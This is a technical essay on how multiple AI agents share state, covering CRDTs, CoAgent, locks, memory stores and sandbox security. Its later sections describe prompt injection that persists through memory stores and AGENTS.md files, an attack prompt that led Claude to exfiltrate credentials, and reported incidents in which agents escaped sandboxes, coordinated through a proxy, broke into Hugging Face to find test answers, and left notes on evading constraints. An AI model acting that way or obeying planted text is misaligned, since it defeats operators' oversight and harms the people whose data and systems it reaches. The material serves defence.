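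The other drawback is that conflicts often surface late. Liu and colleagues found that most worktree conflicts appeared only at the merge, after agents had finished work based on incompatible decisions. Lyu and colleagues add that a reviewer resolving such a conflict sees only the resulting code and usually cannot reconstruct why each agent wrote it that way.

Separate copies work well when the tasks are independent. In PaperBench, agents write the code for published machine-learning research, and a model grades it. With Claude, worktrees gave the best score on six of the 20 papers. On one paper whose parts fitted into separate files, they scored 98.2 and STORM 72.8. Separate copies also did better in CAID's evaluation, but the comparison was with a shared folder without version checks, so it does not contradict STORM's results.

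### Keeping the last write

Some shared storage systems accept every write and keep only the latest version of each file. Tensorlake, which offers a file system that many sandboxes can mount at once, documents this rule. The server puts all updates in a single order. Changes to different files all survive, even if the files are in the same folder. If two agents change the same file, the later update replaces the earlier one without an error or a warning.

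This behaviour suits a file that should only hold the latest state, such as a note of what agent A is currently doing, because nobody needs the old status. For the stock file, the same rule causes a lost update. The agents also do not see each other's changes immediately, because a small edit normally takes about a second plus the upload time to reach the shared version.

Tensorlake advises customers to give each agent its own folder, or to have each agent write a separate file and combine the files when reading. The wholesaler could give A and B separate sales files. A's file would list 30 units and B's 20, and a program that needs the current stock would subtract both from 100. The agents never write to the same file, so they can't overwrite each other's sales. But they could still sell more than the warehouse has.

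### Data types that merge automatically

Conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs) build this kind of combination into the data itself. Each agent can change its own copy immediately, and the copies then exchange changes. The rules for combining changes give the same result whatever order they arrive in, so all copies end up identical without locks or rejected changes.

A CRDT counter keeps a separate total for each agent. If A subtracts 30 and B subtracts 20 from a stock of 100, every copy arrives at 50. But if only 40 units remain, both subtractions still succeed and every copy arrives at −10, an impossible stock. To enforce a rule such as "never below zero", an agent has to wait until it knows about the other's sale before it sells, and CRDTs avoid that kind of waiting.

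*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) uses this approach for coding agents. One agent writes the outline of a program and marks the missing parts. Up to five others then fill them in, working in a shared document where they can see each other's edits as they appear. If two agents insert text at the same place, the document keeps both insertions in the same order for every agent.

In the tests, agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5 built six small web applications, each 50 times working in turn and 50 times in parallel. All 600 runs finished without a failed merge. Parallel work was 21% faster on the simplest task, a game of noughts and crosses, but 39% slower on a program that visualises algorithms. One reason for the slowdown was that parallel agents wrote up to 189% more code on the complex tasks. The study did not compare CRDTs with locks or version checks, so it cannot show which is faster.

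Copies that agree may still contain a broken program. For example, two agents can declare the same variable, and the document will keep both declarations. Pugachev estimates that 5 to 10% of runs had such conflicts, based on an inspection of 60 runs. The same passage gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. Both are above the overall estimate, so the true rate could be much higher.

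CodeCRDT uses a last-writer-wins rule to assign tasks. An agent writes its name next to a task, waits 50 milliseconds and reads the entry again. If its name is still there, it starts work. This is safe only if all competing claims have arrived by then. Pugachev reports that half of all updates take longer than 50 milliseconds and one in 20 takes more than 200, so two agents could both start the same task. In Kleppmann's terms, the rule is good enough for an efficiency lock, but not for deciding which agent may place an order.

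### Notices and repair in CoAgent

Locks and version checks handle every conflict the same way because an ordinary program cannot determine whether a change is relevant to its task. A language model often can, so Lyu and colleagues built CoAgent to tell an agent what has changed and let the model decide what to correct.

Notices alone could keep agents revising their work forever. Suppose *x* and *y* both start at 100, and A must set *x* to half of *y* while B must set *y* to half of *x*. Both write 50. Each then receives a notice that the other value has changed and writes 25, then 12.5, and so on. CoAgent prevents this by fixing an order before the agents start and sending notices only from earlier agents to later ones. If A comes first, it sets *x* to 50. B receives a notice of the change and sets *y* to 25, and both are finished. They would have reached the same result by working one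 after the other.

Under CoAgent's protocol, an agent reading a value sees changes made by agents earlier in the order but not those made by later agents. An agent's write takes effect immediately, and CoAgent corrects the sequence if a later agent has already written. If an earlier agent changes something that a later one has read, CoAgent notifies the later agent before its next step.

For the stock file, with A first in the order but B faster, this gives:

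| Event | Stock file |
|---|---|
| A and B both read 100 | 100 |
| B writes 80 | 80 |
| A writes 70. CoAgent records this as coming before B's write and leaves B's figure in place | 80 |
| CoAgent notifies B that A changed the stock to 70 | 80 |
| B's model recognises that its own figure depended on the old stock, and writes 50 | 50 |

B does not have to repeat the rest of its work. If A had only added a note about the shelf, B's model could have dismissed the notice and carried on.

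### Inverse actions

Some changes depend on the value they replace, such as adding an item to a list. If one of these arrives late, CoAgent has to undo later agents' changes, make the late change and then reapply the others. It cannot keep private copies because many systems that agents work on, such as a running cluster, cannot be copied and merged back later.

Undoing a change in such a system takes another action. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) introduced this idea for long database transactions. A saga is a long transaction divided into shorter ones so that other work can run in between. The database guarantees that either all the parts succeed or compensating transactions make up for those that already took effect. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* explains that compensation reverses the meaning of a change rather than restoring the earlier state.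 For example, cancelling A's sale this way would add 30 units to the current stock, which avoids Planarian's problem of erasing B's sale.

Like Planarian, CoAgent prepares an inverse before each change, but in CoAgent every tool has to supply its own inverse. The inverse restores the earlier state exactly, which is safe because CoAgent first undoes all changes that come later in the order.

Tool calls that send payments or emails cannot be undone. CoAgent refuses such calls until every agent earlier in the order has finished, then notifies the waiting agent that it may proceed. If the wholesaler's "orders" tool cannot cancel a shipment, B would have to wait for A to finish before placing an order. This is slow, but it prevents B from shipping goods based on a stock figure that A is about to change.

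### Results on ten conflicting workloads

Lyu and colleagues tested CoAgent on ten pairs of tasks, half from a simulated office and half from live computer clusters. They designed the second task in each pair to conflict with the first. An inexpensive model, DeepSeek v4 flash, ran each pair ten times under every method. A trial passed if its result was serializable.

| Method | Average speed on ten workloads | Time for the cluster example |
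|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 1 | 50.2 s |
| No coordination | about 1.5 | 31.8 s, wrong result |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 | 53.1 s |
| Version check on the whole task | 0.93 | 63.7 s |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 32.8 s |

Without coordination, only 13% of trials passed. Two-phase locking corrected most of the errors but saved almost no time. Agents read widely when they start, so both soon held shared locks on things the other needed to change, which caused 0.81 deadlocks per trial. With version checks on the whole task, trials averaged 0.95 restarts and used 1.83 times as many tokens as serial work, compared with 1.15 times for CoAgent.

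In the cluster example, B received a notice as soon as A repaired the faulty image. B checked the new value, saw that the change affected only the image of its trial copy, and corrected it with one command, finishing 6.4 seconds after A's change. When a version check covered the whole task instead, B discarded about 32 seconds of work and started again.

These figures apply to two agents that are almost certain to collide. When conflicts are rare, locks and version checks interrupt few tasks, so CoAgent's advantage would be much smaller. Its overhead would remain, because each tool still needs a declaration of what it reads and writes, and an operation that undoes it. CoAgent gives this job to a separate agent that can inspect the system but not change it. On 71 cluster tasks, that agent built a library of 25 tools. Agents with the library solved 63 of the tasks, while agents with an ordinary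 shell solved 45. The tasks did not run at the same time, so this result reflects the quality of the tools rather than how well CoAgent handles conflicts.

### What CoAgent asks of the model

CoAgent guarantees a serializable result only if three assumptions hold. Each agent must be able to do its task correctly when running alone. All reads and writes must go through tools with accurate declarations. An agent notified of a change must correctly judge which of its actions the change affects.

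The last assumption failed in five of 100 trials, in which the model received the notice but wrongly treated the change as irrelevant. Such an error produces no warning because the agent continues as normal, whereas a version check rejects an outdated write regardless of the model's assessment.

A 5% failure rate becomes serious when an agent receives many notices. If the agent had an independent 5% chance of misjudging each notice, the chance of at least one error in ten notices would be 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. The study counted failures per trial, so the rate per notice may be different, and Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to do better. An operator could keep the mechanical check for values where a mistake would do a lot of damage and use notices for the rest.

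The second assumption is also demanding, because if a tool reads something it does not declare, the agent gets no notice when that thing changes. Lyu and colleagues mention S-Bus, a system that uses agents' web traffic to reconstruct what they have read. It missed 74% of the reads in a test on coding tasks. CoAgent therefore bars agents from using an unrestricted shell. STORM allows one, but its version check does not cover anything an agent reads or writes through that shell.

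### Why the two studies disagree about version checks

Liu and colleagues present version checks as a good basis for agent teamwork, while Lyu and colleagues found them slower than having agents work one at a time. The main difference is how much work a refusal discards. When STORM refuses a write, the agent keeps its conversation, its earlier edits and most of its plan, whereas the version check in Lyu and colleagues' experiment discards the agent's entire task.

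The earlier conflict formula shows how much this matters. If relevant changes arrive at an average rate *r*, an attempt of length *T* succeeds with probability exp(−*rT*). An agent that repeats failed attempts therefore needs exp(*rT*) attempts on average, which take

*T* × exp(*rT*)

in total. With one change every ten minutes, a ten-minute task that the agent has to repeat as a whole takes about 27 minutes. If the agent saves its work in five edits of two minutes each, and repeats only the edits that the system refuses, the task takes about 12 minutes. The calculation assumes that a repeated attempt takes as long as the first, which overstates the cost for an agent that still remembers its reasoning.

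*TomasuLLM* (2026) uses an even smaller unit, the single tool call. It speeds up a single agent by running likely next tool calls early, each in a private copy of the files. Before using a result, it checks whether any file that the call read has changed. If one has, it discards that call's copy and runs the call again, which takes seconds.

However, small units give a weaker guarantee. Suppose A writes a price list based on the stock file, the stock changes, and A then tries to write a delivery schedule. STORM rejects the schedule and A reads the stock file again, but nothing makes A correct the price list. A check on the whole task would have caught the outdated price list. CoAgent is designed to cover the whole task and repair only the affected parts, but it relies on the model's judgement to do so.

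The workloads also differed. STORM's manager gives each engineer different files, so most edits do not collide, while Lyu and colleagues chose tasks in which edits collide. At Cursor, version checks were more robust than locks, but the agents became productive only after planners divided the work, which fits this explanation.

The right method therefore depends on the kind of state and on how often agents will collide over it:

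| Kind of state | Suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A number with a simple rule, such as the stock | One tool that checks the condition and makes the change in a single step | Misses any condition that nobody wrote down |
| A document that agents rarely edit at the same time | Hash or version check on the document | Refuses harmless changes, and ignores other files the text relied on |
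| Files that depend on each other, such as a program's code | Version check on every file the agent has read, with comments on the purpose of changes | Shell commands bypass it, and busy files cause many refusals |
| Parts of a project with little in common | Separate copies, then merging and tests | Incompatible decisions appear late |
| A status that one agent owns | Last-writer-wins storage | Silently loses changes if a second agent writes |
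| Notes and tallies that only need to include everyone's additions | CRDT, or one file per agent | Cannot enforce a limit such as "never below zero" |
| A live system with reversible changes and frequent conflicts | Fixed order, notices and inverse actions | Depends on the model's judgement and on accurate tool declarations |
| Payments, emails and shipments | Hold the call until the work it depends on is final | Delays the action |

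## The security boundary around stored state

Version checks and notices help agents that are trying to keep the stock figure right. They do much less when a planted sentence has misled an agent, or when an agent has found a shortcut that nobody foresaw. The damage then depends on which stored records the agent can read or change, and on who relies on those records afterwards. For the wholesaler, a sound arrangement would look like this:

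| Stored state | Who may read it | Who may write it | What enforces this | Does it survive the session? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace files | Agents whose sandboxes mount them | Agents with a writable mount, but only a service may change the stock file | Access mode of each mount | Yes, if they are in a mounted folder |
| Memory stores | Sessions with the store attached, and the operator | Attached sessions with write access, and the operator | Access mode of the mount | Yes |
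| Session log | Harness and operator | Harness, which can only add entries | Log service outside the sandbox | Yes |
| Credentials | Gateway | Operator | Vault | Yes |
| Gateway policy | Gateway and operator | Operator | Storage that no sandbox mounts | Yes |
| Lock records | Lock service, which tells agents whether a lock is free | Lock service, at an agent's request | Lock service outside the sandboxes | Only until the lease expires |

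A and B must change workspace files to do their jobs, so the mount can protect most of these files from the reporting agent but not from A and B. Any mistakes or planted text in the mounted folder remain after the sandbox is gone, whereas files in the sandbox's own file tree disappear with it.

Credentials need the strictest rule on reading, but the danger with the gateway's policy is that an agent could change it. If the policy were a file in the shared folder, A could raise the limit on an order from 50 units to 5,000, and the gateway would then approve an order for 3,000. An agent could also reset the running total behind a daily limit, or turn off monitoring if it had write access to that setting.

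### Why the session log is outside the sandbox

People rely on the session log when something goes wrong inside the sandbox. If A's code could edit the log, a planted instruction might lead A to place an order and then delete the entry, leaving the wholesaler with a shipment nobody could explain. The code can't alter or delete entries if the log is append-only and only a harness the code can't reach can write to it.

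The log also holds the agent's history. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the harness summarises or deletes parts of it, and Anthropic points out that it is hard to know in advance which parts a later step will need. In Anthropic's hosted service, the full record stays in the log, and the harness can fetch any stretch of it with `getEvents()`. If A's summary leaves out an order, the harness can look up the events around it. Code that could alter the log could therefore also alter the history that A's model is given.

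Protecting the log from edits doesn't make its contents trustworthy. The log contains tool results as well as decisions, so it can include a sentence planted in a delivery note, which may return to the conversation when a new harness resumes the session. Anthropic's staff faced a similar risk when they discussed a working attack prompt on Slack, which some internal agents read. After someone pointed this out, they added a marker to the thread that would show if an agent picked up the text. Logs can also contain secrets printed by tools, which is a reason to limit who reads them.

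### Anthropic's memory stores

Each session in Anthropic's hosted service starts with an empty conversation, so an agent loses what it learned in earlier sessions unless someone saved it. One place to save it is a memory store, a collection of text documents that many sessions can share. The operator creates the store, can fill it with reference material, and attaches it when starting a session. The service then mounts the store as a folder under `/mnt/memory/`, where the agent uses the same tools as for any other file.

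The service also adds a note about each store to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the conversation. According to Anthropic, the note gives the folder's path, its access mode, a description of the contents and any instructions from the operator, up to 4,096 characters.

A store is either read-only or read-write. The file system enforces the choice, so a read-only store also rejects writes from a shell command. The default is read-write, so an operator who forgets the setting grants the wider access. This goes against Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. Anthropic recommends read-only access for reference material and for any store the agent doesn't need to change.

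The service sets these limits:

- A document can hold 100 kB of text, or about 25,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process).
- A store can hold 2,000 documents. When it is full, agents can still edit existing documents but can't add new ones.
- A session can use eight stores. The operator has to attach them at the start and can't add or remove one while the session is running.

The last rule matters when the operator finds harmful text in a store, because the sessions already using it keep their access. The operator then has to correct the document or end those sessions. Archiving makes the whole store read-only and keeps new sessions from using it, but the operator can't reverse this.

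Every change creates a new version that nobody can edit, and the service records which session made the change. Versions remain even if an agent deletes the document. The service keeps them for 30 days, and the most recent ones for longer, so an operator who wants a complete history has to export it. There is no restore command, so to go back, the operator fetches the old version and writes its text into the document again, which creates another version.

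If a document contained a password, the operator can redact any old version that includes it. Redaction removes the text but keeps the record of who changed it and when. The operator can't redact the current version, so they have to replace it first. Even after redaction, the operator still has to change the password.

### How planted text reaches later sessions

Suppose a delivery note contains a false statement that the wholesaler always ships the full 50 units of Northgate's goods. Without memory, A may act on the statement in that session, but a new session is unaffected unless it reads the same note. With a writable store, the effect can last much longer:

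1. A reads the delivery note and saves the statement as a company rule.
2. The session ends, but the document remains in the store.
3. B starts a new session with the same store attached. The system prompt directs B to the store for the company's rules.
4. B reads the rule. Nothing in its text shows that it came from a supplier, so B treats it as the wholesaler's own.
5. A customer asks for 10 units, and B orders 50. The gateway allows the order because its quantity and supplier comply with the policy.

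The version history would show that A's session wrote the rule, but B sees only the document. Anthropic warns in its documentation that an injection can write malicious text into a store, which later sessions then read "as trusted memory". The company sees the same risk in instruction files, mounted workspaces and the folders where scheduled agents keep their state, since agents reload these when they start.

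A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose an agent runs one session on each of 250 working days, and planted text has a 0.1% chance of misleading it each day. Without memory, the expected number of affected sessions is 250 × 0.001, or 0.25 a year. If the first success saves the text permanently and every later session follows it, the expected number is

Σ (1 − 0.999<sup>*d*</sup>) for *d* = 1 to 250,

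which is about 29. The chance that the text ever succeeds is the same in both cases, about 22%, but with memory a single success affects all the remaining days. The calculation assumes that the daily chances are independent and that nobody finds the text. Real agents would sometimes ignore the saved rule, so 29 is an upper estimate for these numbers.

Jing and colleagues call shared memory a high-risk surface in its own right. They cite *Trojan Hippo*, a study in which attackers later used poisoned memory to steal data or control an agent, and conclude that memory is much harder to roll back once several agents share it.

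Misleading text can also come from the agent itself. Platformer's *a big week for ai denialism* quotes a Reuters report, based on three unnamed sources, that an OpenAI agent left notes, apparently meant for later versions of itself, on how agents could free themselves from the company's internal constraints. A filter that looks only for text from outsiders would miss such notes.

### Defences for shared memory

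Read-only mounts are the strongest defence because they don't rely on anyone recognising harmful text, but they also prevent the agent from saving what it learns. In Anthropic's announcement of the memory feature, the Japanese company Rakuten credits the feature with 97% fewer first-pass errors. The announcement doesn't describe how Rakuten measured this, but the figure shows why operators would be reluctant to make every store read-only.

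The operator can instead set write access according to what each session reads. An agent that processes delivery notes gets read-only access, and an agent that handles only the wholesaler's own records may write. The separation fails if the first agent copies a supplier's statement into a workspace file that the second agent reads.

Giving each customer, team or agent its own store limits how far bad text can spread. Jing and colleagues suggest that dividing memory this way may remain effective for longer than filtering prompts. But a session that can read one store and write to another can carry text between them, so a session that reads a customer's store should not be able to write to the store that holds the company's rules.

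Reviewers can catch poisoned text already in the store, but a full store holds up to 50 million tokens, more than anyone will read. Reviewing only new versions is more realistic. Anthropic's service can also combine scattered memories into a new store without changing the original, so the operator can compare the two before switching. But a poisoned rule can look ordinary. "Always ship 50 units from Northgate" contains no suspicious command, and a reviewer would have to know the company's real rule to notice the error. Anthropic expects classifiers that check saved text at the start of a session to become more common, but they would have the same problem.

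Rollback works only after someone has found the bad text. The version history identifies the session that wrote it, so the operator can check everything else that session saved. But restoring last week's version also removes any correct additions made since, and it doesn't correct documents and orders that other agents based on the false rule. If agents edit a document often and the false rule goes unnoticed for more than 30 days, the last clean version may be gone.

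### Files that trusted programs load later

A sandbox limits what code can do while it runs, but files the code leaves in a mounted folder can affect programs that don't have those limits. Suppose the wholesaler's office server runs a nightly backup script from the shared folder. Agent A can't reach the server, but it can edit the script, and that night the server will run the edited version with its own permissions. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) describes research by Pillar Security in which an agent stayed inside its sandbox, but a trusted program later ran a file the agent had written.

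Many programs take instructions from settings files as well as from scripts. A code editor may start a tool named in a project's settings, and a build program runs whatever steps its configuration lists. The sandbox handles writes to these files the same way it handles writes to ordinary data, such as a stock list.

The three flaws in how Claude Code handled project folders had the same cause, except that the harmful file arrived with the project. In the most direct case, someone else's project, downloaded for review, could define a hook (an automatic command) in its settings. Claude Code read the settings at startup, so the hook ran before the developer had agreed to trust the folder.

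Since the fix, Claude Code waits for that agreement before it reads or runs the folder's configuration. Anthropic advises developers to treat accepting connections from the same computer, opening a project and loading its settings as they would treat a request from the internet.

With the fix, the program asks for consent before the folder's settings can do harm, but the user still has to judge the risk correctly. A developer who wants to review a project will probably accept the folder, often without reading its settings. The user also judges only the files as they are at that moment. If an agent changes the settings a week later, the earlier consent covers the changed settings too unless the program asks again.

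Files that only a model reads can have a similar effect. Coding agents often look for an instruction file such as `AGENTS.md` in the folder where they start. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes a case from October 2026 in which the company Forever Security found such a file in a customer's downloads folder, with instructions for agents to install malicious software. Forever stopped the agent before any of that code ran, but could not determine how the file got there. In the company's tests, similar files took control of both Codex and Claude Code.

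The operator can reduce these risks by keeping scripts and settings for trusted programs outside the writable mounts, or by mounting them read-only. Programs that have to process the agent's files can run in their own sandbox. Staging also helps if the list of changes is short enough to read, because the user can then see a change to the backup script before it reaches the real folder.

### What locks protect against

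An advisory lock doesn't grant or revoke access to a file. It prevents accidental conflicts between agents A and B as long as both use it, and the mount has to block access by everyone else.

A lock can't protect a file from a misled agent that can edit the lock record. If the lock is a file in the shared folder, agent A can delete agent B's lock, perhaps because it looks abandoned or because A is following planted instructions, and then both agents can write to the stock file. The lock service therefore has to keep the record where neither sandbox can reach it.

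Fencing tokens have a similar limit. They block late writes from an honest agent, but the storage must be able to verify that each token is genuine. Otherwise, an agent might forge a token numbered one million when the current number is 34, and the storage would accept its write and then reject every write with a lower number. To prevent this, the lock service can sign each token, or the storage can check with the service that it issued the token to that agent.

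Even if a lock is properly protected, an agent that holds the lock on the stock file all day stops every other sale. The service needs both a time limit and a fair queue, because with only a time limit, the agent could request the lock again the moment its hold expires. If no agent can hold the lock for longer than *h* and *k* agents are ahead of B, B waits at most *k* × *h*. With a limit of 60 seconds and three agents ahead, that is three minutes. The service has to count agents, not sessions, or one agent could fill the queue by opening many sessions.

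### The gap between check and use

A check offers little protection if the checked data can change before the program uses it, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Suppose the "orders" tool accepted the name of an order file in the shared folder instead of a quantity. The gateway opens the file, finds an order for 30 units and approves it, then opens the file again to forward the order. If the quantity changes to 3,000 between the two reads, the warehouse ships 3,000 units even though the gateway approved only 30.

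Shortening the gap makes accidental collisions between agents rare, but the gap has to be closed completely to stop an attacker, whose code can time its attempts and keep trying. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 20,000 independent attempts have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once.

The gateway can read the order file once, then check and forward its own copy. Similarly, a user approves a script as it is at that moment, so the harness can store the script's hash with the approval and ask again if the hash has changed.

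A private copy isn't enough for a value that other agents also change, such as the stock. A copy that shows 100 units will still show 100 after another agent has sold them. Checking that 30 units remain and subtracting them therefore has to be one indivisible step.

That step also has to run on the trusted side, in a service that A's code can't alter. If a program in A's sandbox ran the check and then sent the write to storage, a misled agent could skip the check, and the storage system couldn't detect the omission. If the service ran the check but left the write to A, A could write a different figure from the one it had approved.

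Anthropic's memory service can compare a document's hash and update the document in one server-side operation, but the writer decides whether to send a hash. The check therefore protects against a hostile writer no better than an advisory lock does. To make the check compulsory, an operator can mount the store read-only and give the agents an update tool behind the gateway that always sends the hash.

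### Is containment enough?

The best evidence that agents need containment is an Anthropic test in which Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs, after an employee had pasted in the prompt in good faith. Every run used the same prompt, so the result doesn't show how often such attacks succeed in general. For that prompt, the result is consistent with a true success rate of about 80% to almost 100%. Anthropic thinks a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same.

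File boundaries or network rules would have stopped that theft, but the same trick could work with a request that stays inside the boundary. If an employee had pasted in a prompt that quietly changed the price list, neither a vault nor a network rule could have prevented the damage.

How well the isolation holds is less certain than it was in the spring. On 25 May 2026, Anthropic reported that the hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp had held while its own network proxy failed, but this finding concerns its own products in normal use. In September, Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quoted a post from the security firm Trail of Bits about GPT 5.6-Cyber, a model with hacking skills. The post's author concluded that an ordinary virtual machine "is not enough to contain a modern, cyber-capable AI agent". Harmless-looking features, such as a simulated display, gave the model more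 to attack.

The two findings are compatible, since software can withstand agents doing office work and still fail against a model that is good at finding flaws. The wholesaler's situation is closer to Anthropic's today. But general models are also getting better at finding flaws, so the operator should remove every feature of the virtual machine that the agents don't use and install security updates quickly.

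In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Johns Hopkins cryptographer Green describes how agents in OpenAI's training and testing systems began looking for a way onto the internet in April 2026. Their only permitted connection led to a proxy that supplied software packages. By late May they had found previously unknown flaws in the proxy and used them to get out. They also made the proxy a shared message board, where they divided up work. Later they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a security test.

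Willison (2026) quotes Green on what this means for other agents. The agents were in separate sandboxes but could leave each other instructions in the shared package store, and those instructions changed what the recipients did. Green calls a text that takes over an agent, and an agent that passes the text on, "the two halves of a worm". Email, shared documents and chat could carry such instructions between personal agents, as the package store did at OpenAI. OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will pass on self-replicating injections, though Green knows of no case outside a laboratory.

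Agents A and B have separate kernels and network rules, but they share a folder and perhaps a memory store, so text that misleads A can reach B without breaking through either sandbox. Stronger virtual machines would not prevent this. It is a strong objection to judging each sandbox separately. The operator has to treat the shared store as a communication channel and decide who may write to it and what agents may do after reading it.

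Defenders of containment reply that OpenAI's sandboxes were weak. Willison quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who believes that an open model from 2025 with suitable tools could also have escaped from them. Anthropic's incidents support this view. In a review of 141,006 test runs, the company found six in which Claude had attacked real organisations. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner company had left the connection open.

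Relying instead on the model, or on a second model, looks worse. Willison also reports that the researcher Johann Rehberger attacked Claude Code's auto mode and, by his own account, succeeded about 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude detected the harmful program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox, restricting their network access, monitoring them, and keeping credentials and personal folders out of their reach.

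Ptacek's point helps explain the incidents, but it offers little reassurance to anyone who depends on a sandbox. If leading AI companies leave a connection open by mistake or put off a security update, a wholesaler will probably make similar mistakes. A sandbox also needs people who respond when something tests its boundary. According to Green, an OpenAI team saw an agent posting on the message board in late May and did nothing. The company acted only in early July, when the agents' traffic crashed the proxy. It then rebuilt the machine but didn't fix a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

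People also disagree about what kind of problem this is. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write that the AI safety community has largely seen the incidents as a crisis of alignment, the effort to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. They look for a middle ground between that view and the one held in cybersecurity. For an operator, the distinction matters little at first, because a misaligned model and a hijacked one need the same security boundary. It matters more when the model searches for flaws in that boundary, because the operator then can't assume that flaws will go unnoticed until an outsider reports them.

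Even perfect isolation doesn't stop an agent from misusing the actions it is allowed to take. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource and what it may do there. In its example, a gym's agent had permissions that specified which service it could call, but not whose reservation it could change. CoSAI recommends tying each action to a person, an operation, a resource and a condition, and giving a helper agent no more authority than the agent that started it. The wholesaler could apply this by letting A order only the product and quantity in an open customer order. B's order for 50 units would then fail because the customer had asked for 10, even with the false rule still in memory.
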